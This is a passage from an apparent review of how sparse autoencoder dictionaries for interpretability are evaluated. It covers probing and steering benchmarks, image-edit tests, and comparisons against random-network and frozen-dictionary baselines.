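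They expected latents to help most when labeled data were poor, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts might be harder to mislead. So they tested four conditions: as few as two training examples, classes of very unequal size, up to half of the labels flipped at random, and test texts that differed from the training texts.

For the first two conditions, they compared a toolkit of five standard methods, including logistic regression, with one that also included classifiers based on latents. For each task, they chose the method from each toolkit that did best on validation data and reported its AUROC on separate test data. If a latent-based classifier wins on validation data by 0.91 to 0.90 but loses on test data by 0.87 to 0.89, adding it to the toolkit reduces performance by 0.02. This procedure prevents researchers from trying many autoencoders and reporting whichever happens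 to do best on the test data.

With plentiful data and balanced classes, the procedure chose latents for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Latents also did not improve average performance when data were scarce or classes were unbalanced. Validation data are a poor basis for choosing a method when labels are flipped or texts are changed, so the researchers compared latents directly with logistic regression in those settings, and latents did worse. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

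An earlier study had found a slight advantage for latents using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When they also used the whole text, latents beat the last-token baseline on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. The share fell to 8.7% when the baseline could use the whole text too, so much of the apparent advantage had come from limiting the baseline to the last token.

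The tasks are still useful for comparing autoencoders. Chanin found that a version of sparse probing based on these 113 data sets was the most reliable test in the audit. With one latent, it could detect differences between dictionaries as small as 0.004, compared with 0.035 for the original version, but it could not reliably distinguish variants of the same design.

Kantamneni and colleagues describe probing as a proxy for usefulness and acknowledge that even a dictionary of the true features might help a classifier only a little. Their results are strong evidence against using current autoencoders for probing, but weaker evidence that the latents are wrong.

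### Steering a model's output

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts in text and for steering, which means changing a model's activations to make its output express a chosen concept. The concepts, 500 for each of four layers, came from written descriptions of autoencoder latents for Gemma 2 models. A language model wrote texts that expressed each concept, and methods that learn from labels could use 144 examples per concept. The detection test also included texts that used a related word in another sense, such as "bank" meaning a lender when the concept is a riverbank.

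For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is zero, the score is zero, so a method can't succeed by making the model repeat one word.

Prompting the model to include the concept worked best, followed by finetuning. One of the best and simplest detection methods subtracts the average activation of texts without the concept from the average of texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. Autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

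Part of the problem may have been that Wu and colleagues relied on automated descriptions to link concepts to latents, so a bad description could make them steer with the wrong latent. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by subject. They matched latents to tags by how often each latent was active in posts with and without the tag, kept latents that seemed able to affect the output, and chose a steering strength for each one. Steering then came close to the score that AxBench had reported for LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains few parameters, but still did worse than prompting.

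This is good evidence that the original comparison underestimated autoencoders, but it doesn't show that they match finetuning. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best pairs of latents and tags from each set of matches, while the LoRA score covers AxBench's own concepts. Their method also needs labeled data, which removes one of the main reasons for using an unsupervised dictionary.

### Do interpretable dictionaries steer better?

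*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* found only a modest relationship between dictionaries' autointerpretability scores and how well they worked for steering. Kendall's τ between the two was about 0.30, so the more interpretable of two dictionaries was also better for steering roughly 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was about 0.25 after controlling for differences in design. It was strongest among the sparsest dictionaries and sometimes reversed when many latents were active. Someone who needs a dictionary for steering should therefore test steering directly.

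Jørgensen and Hansen found signs that both sparse and less sparse dictionaries can be used to steer well once researchers have identified suitable latents. A dictionary can contain such latents even if its average interpretability is a poor guide to them.

### Editing one attribute of an image

Image data sets that people have labeled in detail are another source of known concepts. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used 312 attributes of birds, such as belly pattern and leg color, and 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes. They trained autoencoders on the outputs of two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2.

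Their matching method can assign several latents to one attribute. It selects the latent that best fits the attribute, sets aside the images where that latent is active, and looks for another latent that fits the remaining images. It stops after three latents or when the combined F1 no longer improves. Suppose ten images show a striped belly. A latent active on six of them and no other images has an F1 of 0.75. Adding a latent active on the other four and on one image without a striped belly raises the combined F1 to about 0.95.

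A latent could still match an attribute well by responding to something that merely accompanies it. For example, if striped bellies were common in birds photographed on water, a latent for water would match them fairly well. To test for this, the researchers used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a solid or a striped belly. After checking the edits, they had 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes in which one kind of object had been removed from one picture.

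Latents matched to an added attribute should switch on, and those matched to a removed attribute should switch off. If the first group switches on in 40% of pairs and off in 5%, its average response is 0.35. If the second group switches on in 5% and off in 30%, its average response is −0.25. The final score is the first response minus the second, or 0.60 in this example. Untrained autoencoders scored near zero.

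Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded worse to the edits. With TopK autoencoders trained on bird images, matching improved up to 2,048 latents, even after subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size, while the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. In the everyday scenes, the response for TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders peaked at about 512 to 1,024 latents. Matryoshka autoencoders kept improving up to 2,048 latents but scored lower overall.

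Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but the best size probably depends on the data. The bird collection has only about 12,000 images, so the largest dictionaries may have had too few examples to learn from. Some edits were also imperfect, and in a blind check reviewers rejected about 11% of the bird pairs that had passed an automatic filter. More generally, a match with human labels is not enough to show that a dictionary is good. In the everyday scenes, dictionaries with higher matching scores did not respond better to the edits.

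### When the chosen concepts are the wrong ones

A low score on known concepts could also mean that the network uses different concepts from the researchers. In the board-game models, latents tended to represent "my king is pinned" instead of "the white king is pinned". A test based on white and black pieces would have given those latents low scores even though they reflected how the network represents the board. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues avoided this by using only positions with White to move, where the two descriptions mean the same thing, but they knew to do so from earlier research.

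Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that tests like theirs "risk overlooking useful feature dictionaries that do not align with this human-chosen ontology". To guard against this, they build the supervised dictionary first. If replacing one entry reliably changes the model's answer in the expected way, the chosen attributes capture information that the model uses, so an autoencoder's failure is more informative. They tried other sets of attributes and found none that worked better.

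A linear probe gives weaker evidence, because it can show that the activations contain a concept but not that the network uses it. Most of the 113 classification tasks are supported only by probes, so a dictionary without a latent for front-page headlines, for example, may not have missed anything important to the network.

### Known and unknown concepts

Kantamneni and colleagues argue that if autoencoders improve understanding of networks, their dictionaries should help with "a real, hard-to-fake model control or explainability task". A comparison with strong alternatives on such a task is much harder to pass by accident than a reconstruction test.

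*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the negative results come from the wrong kind of task, and that autoencoders are "powerful tools for discovering unknown concepts" even if they are less effective for acting on known ones. In probing and steering, the researcher supplies the concept, so a method that learns from labeled examples has an obvious advantage. In discovery, the researcher has to find the concept without a list of candidates, as when an auditor wants to know what biases a model's decisions or a medical researcher wants to know what predicts an illness.

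Two findings by Kantamneni and colleagues bear on this dispute. In a data set of human and AI-written texts, a latent that responded mainly to punctuation separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82. This led the researchers to notice that the AI-written texts more often ended with a period and the human ones with a space. In a well-known grammar data set, another latent appeared not to match the labels because many labels were wrong. In a majority vote, three language models rejected 25% of 1,000 sampled labels.

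The researchers then showed that logistic regression could reveal both problems, and concluded that autoencoders were not necessary. But they already knew what to look for because they had first found the problems with latents. The results therefore show that a simpler method could have led to the same discoveries, without showing that it would have done so as often or as quickly. Kantamneni and colleagues note that a classifier finds one broad direction per set of labels, while a dictionary can separate several independent patterns and may already come with written descriptions.

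Tests that begin with a list of concepts can't settle this question. A fairer comparison would be to give researchers data sets with hidden flaws and count how many flaws they find using latents, using ordinary classifiers, and using a language model that reads the texts. The comparison would also need to count false leads, because a dictionary with a million latents will produce many patterns that don't hold up on new data.

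## Comparison with random baselines

A test can show that a dictionary found learned features only if a dictionary for a network without learned features would score lower. Suppose guessing scores 0.5 on some test, a dictionary for a trained network scores 0.85, and one for a network with random weights scores 0.82. The first dictionary scores 0.35 above chance, but training the network accounts for only 0.03 of that. Researchers use the same reasoning when they evaluate clusters with the gap statistic.

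In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues studied saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a neural network's answer. They found that some maps still looked plausible after the network's weights were replaced with random ones. Such a map is poor evidence of what the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites this result alongside a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got apparent brain responses from the standard analysis. Correcting for the number of tests removes that kind of error, but scores that beat chance without beating a randomized network are a harder problem.

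With a feature dictionary, researchers can randomize either the network or the dictionary.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap and colleagues randomized the network. They compared five versions of the Pythia language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Initial:** the model as it was before training.
- **Re-randomized:** a model whose weights are random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained ones.
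- **Re-randomized except embeddings:** the same, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input.
- **Control:** the trained model, with a fresh random vector in place of the embedding every time a token occurs.

For each version, they trained TopK autoencoders with 32 active latents on 100 million tokens, at every layer of the small models and every fourth layer of the largest. They used Llama 3.1 70B to describe 100 latents per autoencoder and scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing, in which a judge decides whether marked tokens fit the description.

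On the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and randomized networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. At the smallest model sizes, the randomized networks scored relatively low, and their gap from the trained networks narrowed as size increased. Reconstruction measures were also more similar between trained and randomized networks than between either and the control. Repeating some experiments with a billion training tokens or different dictionary sizes gave similar results. Loss recovered can't be compared this way, because a random network predicts text badly whether or not reconstructions replace its activations.

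The fuzzing score also did not reflect a large difference between dictionaries. On the one-billion-parameter model, an autoencoder with four active latents and only twice as many latents as dimensions reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard autoencoders, but its latents got similar scores.

The control breaks any consistent link between a token and the network's activations. Its low scores show that latents need such a link to be describable, though the link doesn't have to be learned.

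### Why random networks have describable latents

Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that text already has sparse structure and a random network preserves it. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz + noise, where z lists which features are present and D holds their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same. If one feature is "this token is 'papers'", a dictionary trained on the output can still find it.

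The second hypothesis is that random networks make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a random two-layer network and trained autoencoders on the inputs and outputs. Among the inputs, data built from sparse features was much easier to reconstruct with few latents than random noise. The difference was much smaller among the outputs, which suggests that the network's outputs are fairly sparse whatever the input. Word vectors also became easier to reconstruct with few latents after passing through the network.

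The paper doesn't establish which effect matters more. The second effect could explain good reconstruction, but probably not high fuzzing scores by itself, because in the control, random vectors also pass through a network, yet the resulting latents can't be described.

The examples in the paper fit the first hypothesis. Latents from the randomized networks were active on single tokens such as "papers", "tasks" or "small". The descriptions sometimes missed even these simple patterns. One latent was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its description was about people or entities with authority over something.

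### Measures that separate the networks

To measure how specific a latent is to one token, Heap and colleagues calculated its token entropy:

H = −Σ p(t) ln p(t)

where p(t) is token t's share of the latent's total activation in its strongest examples. A latent active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on four tokens has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39.

In the trained networks, average entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract features. In the randomized networks, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. But high entropy alone does not show that a latent is good, since the control's latents had consistently high entropy and were meaningless. The clearest difference was that only the trained network had latents with both high entropy and high fuzzing scores. These latents respond to many different tokens, but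 a description can still predict when they activate.

This also helps explain an earlier result that seemed to conflict with the new one. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of its latents responded to single tokens, such as "span" and "file". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary subsets of contexts such as code, and the researchers couldn't interpret them sensibly. Autointerpretability scores did distinguish that random model from the trained one, much as they did for the smallest Pythia models.

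Trained and random networks also differ in how stable their latents are across autoencoder training runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares autoencoders for GPT-2 with ones for a randomly initialized network of the same design. For the trained network, a large share of latents reappeared in at least 95% of other runs. That share was far smaller for the random network, although its latents could still get high detection scores. One possible explanation is that GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and each dictionary had only 16,384 latents, so different runs could learn to detect different tokens.

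Another method, in *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), looks for features in a model's own dimensions without training a dictionary. Its average scores were 0.60 to 0.68 on three randomly initialized models and 0.76 to 0.84 on the trained versions. The random scores were above the chance level of 0.5, which the paper attributes to similarities between embeddings that survive random weights. Of 175 features, none reached the method's threshold of 0.75 in two of the random models, and 11 did in the third. Unlike a comparison with chance, a high threshold can therefore exclude most of the signal that remains in a random network.

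The gap between trained and random networks is largest for board games. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues found that autoencoders recovered most of the chess board from a trained network and almost nothing from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because many meaningful concepts correspond to rare words, so a list of tokens already resembles a list of concepts. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or tied to any one move.

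Even in chess, some information is available without much computation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that autoencoders for the first layer scored 0.52 on board reconstruction when the test included pieces on their starting squares, but 0.01 when the researchers excluded those squares. This check requires knowing which answers are easy to guess, and the survey found no equivalent in the standard tests for language models.

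### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomized part of the dictionary instead. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each latent is active, and its decoder directions determine what each latent adds to the reconstruction. They trained three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at random values, and the encoder learns.
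- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder stays random, and the directions learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the encoder learns freely, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

The study compared these baselines with fully trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders at two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. The table shows the main results, from layer 12 of Gemma with 160 active latents. The probing scores use a single latent, and the causal editing scores come from the RAVEL test.

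| Measure | Baseline | Fully trained | Source of the baseline figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 | Probably the soft-frozen decoder, at 0.88 in the main text |
| Probing | 0.69 | 0.72 | Frozen decoder |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 | Soft-frozen decoder |
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 | Soft-frozen decoder |

No single baseline achieved all four. The BatchTopK frozen decoder that scored 0.69 on probing scored only 0.55 on causal editing and explained 57% of the variance. The soft-frozen version that matched full training on causal editing scored 0.66 on probing.

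The baselines also lost more often than the headline result suggests. Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 comparisons on each measure, with three random seeds per version. Fully trained autoencoders had significantly higher explained variance in all 30, probing accuracy in 21 and editing scores in 20. With so few seeds, the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons is weak evidence that the versions performed equally well. Still, the gaps were often small. On probing, the frozen decoder scored 0.69, which is 0.19 above chance. The trained version scored 0.22 above chance, so the frozen decoder achieved 87% of its gain.

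Causal editing is informative at only one of the three layers. An edit with no effect would score about 0.5, because it never changes the intended fact and always preserves the others. At the other two layers, fully trained autoencoders scored 0.51 to 0.53 and the frozen versions 0.48 to 0.52. Neither did much better than an edit with no effect, so their similar scores are weak evidence about the directions.

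### How random the frozen dictionaries are

A direction that must keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can still move a long way towards a learned feature. If the start r and the feature's direction f are perpendicular unit vectors, then 0.8r + 0.6f is a unit vector that meets this restriction and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.6 is far higher than expected by chance.

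Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any soft-frozen direction can reach a cosine of 1 with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out an exact match, but a partial match may be enough to edit a fact. They also tested stricter limits, and the table lists those results alongside the frozen decoder's for BatchTopK autoencoders at layer 12.

| Minimum cosine with random start | Highest cosine with a perpendicular feature | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
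|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasize that probing and editing results changed little between limits of 0.8 and 0.95. But editing performance fell sharply when the directions couldn't move at all. A small learned component therefore seems to account for most of the soft-frozen version's editing success, so that success is poor evidence that random directions edit as well as learned ones.

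Probing and the interpretability test behave differently because they depend only on when latents are active. With the decoder frozen, the encoder can still learn when to activate each latent, so it could respond to real features even though the decoder's directions are random. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the encoder learns to select useful combinations from a very large set of random directions, but they don't claim to have confirmed this.

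The frozen encoder is a stricter baseline for these two tests, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its BatchTopK latents had interpretability scores above 0.7, and its probing score was 0.64. Some of its latents still looked meaningful, but this is less surprising because Bolukbasi and colleagues found themes in the top sentences for random directions in BERT.

Random directions can also contain information about the data. In the headline comparison, the frozen decoder's directions came from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations, so they favored those along which the activations vary most. In the table above, the directions were sampled uniformly, and the BatchTopK version explained 43% of the variance instead of 57%.

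The researchers chose the soft-frozen design after watching a JumpReLU autoencoder train. At 5% of the way through training, it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its directions had barely moved. They infer that much of what looks like feature discovery may come from small adjustments to random directions.

Results on stability suggest this can't be the whole explanation. If two runs each moved a different random direction towards the same feature as far as the soft-frozen limit allows, the resulting directions would have a cosine of about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Yet 30% to 42% of latents met Paulo and Belrose's threshold of 0.7, so many directions in those dictionaries must have moved much further from their starting points.

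### Weak metrics or weak dictionaries

When trained and random dictionaries tie on a metric, the metric may be too weak to detect a real difference, or training may have added little to detect. Korznikov and colleagues have drawn both conclusions. In one version of their abstract, they conclude that current autoencoders "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the ICML 2026 version, they conclude only that current metrics can't certify that autoencoders have learned meaningful features. In the paper itself, they describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against autoencoders.

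Heap and colleagues' results mainly support the first reading. If a random network passes on information about tokens, a good autoencoder should find it, and a description such as "the word 'papers'" is correct. One commenter in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* argues that the scores are similar because single-token latents are the easiest to describe. The commenter cites a latent in a trained network that tracks position in the text and would not expect one in a random network. Heap and colleagues likewise do not claim that autoencoders fail to capture what training adds.

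A third score can separate the two readings for dictionaries. The evaluator needs a reference dictionary known to be good, such as one built from labels or from planted features, and gives all three dictionaries the same test:

- If the random, trained and reference dictionaries all score alike, the metric is weak.
- If the reference scores much higher and the other two tie, the trained dictionary is weak, at least at what the test measures.
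- If the trained dictionary clearly beats the random one, training has added something, and the distance to the reference shows how much is still missing.

On interpretability, the soft-frozen and trained dictionaries scored 0.88 and 0.90, so even a perfect dictionary could beat the trained one by only 0.10. The test also used random inactive passages, which are easy to reject, so the metric is probably the problem, although a perfect dictionary might still score clearly higher on a harder version. Causal editing scores have more room to improve. In SAEBench, a supervised method scored 0.87 on RAVEL, well above the 0.72 and 0.73 of these two dictionaries. If the settings are comparable, that suggests the dictionaries are weak. Chess falls under the third case. On coverage, autoencoders did much better with the trained network than with a random one, but only about half as well as supervised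 probes. The random baseline in that comparison randomizes the network instead of the dictionary.

Both readings can be true. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic experiment, three of four designs recovered few of the planted features, which is evidence of weak dictionaries that doesn't depend on the disputed metrics. Training the frozen versions on planted features would be a more direct test. If they recovered fewer features than ordinary autoencoders but got the same probing scores, the problem would be the probing. If they recovered just as many, the problem would be the training.

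Some tests distinguish random dictionaries from trained ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that frozen random dictionaries do worse than trained ones when a few latents are used to control a specific task, as in Makelov and colleagues' experiments with names. Klotz and colleagues compared trained and completely untrained autoencoders for vision models. Their two measures, matching latents to labels and checking the response to edited images, reliably distinguished the two, but the existing metrics they tried did not.

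### Later uses of random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new design train all three frozen versions on the same data, repeat this with several seeds, and report the gap on each metric instead of a single pass or fail. Each of their autoencoders took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so adding the three baselines would raise the GPU time for one seed from about 12 hours to about 48.

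*SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical-trial predictions, uses a control that takes less compute, a random dictionary with no trained parts. About half of random directions are positive on any token, so the study keeps only the 24 strongest per token, the same number as for the autoencoder. It also compares equal numbers of features from each dictionary. On one of its measures, the success rate was 46% for autoencoder features and 20% for random ones, and on a second set of features it was 38% and 16%. This is evidence that the autoencoder was better than random directions for that task, but a fully random dictionary is easier to beat than one with a trained encoder.

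A random dictionary can also test whether a finding about a network depends on having good features. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) used a trained autoencoder to measure how fine-tuning changed which latents were active together in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. They also detected the change with a random dictionary. This makes the finding more credible because it doesn't rely on one particular autoencoder, but it also means the finding is no evidence that the autoencoder's latents are the network's real features.
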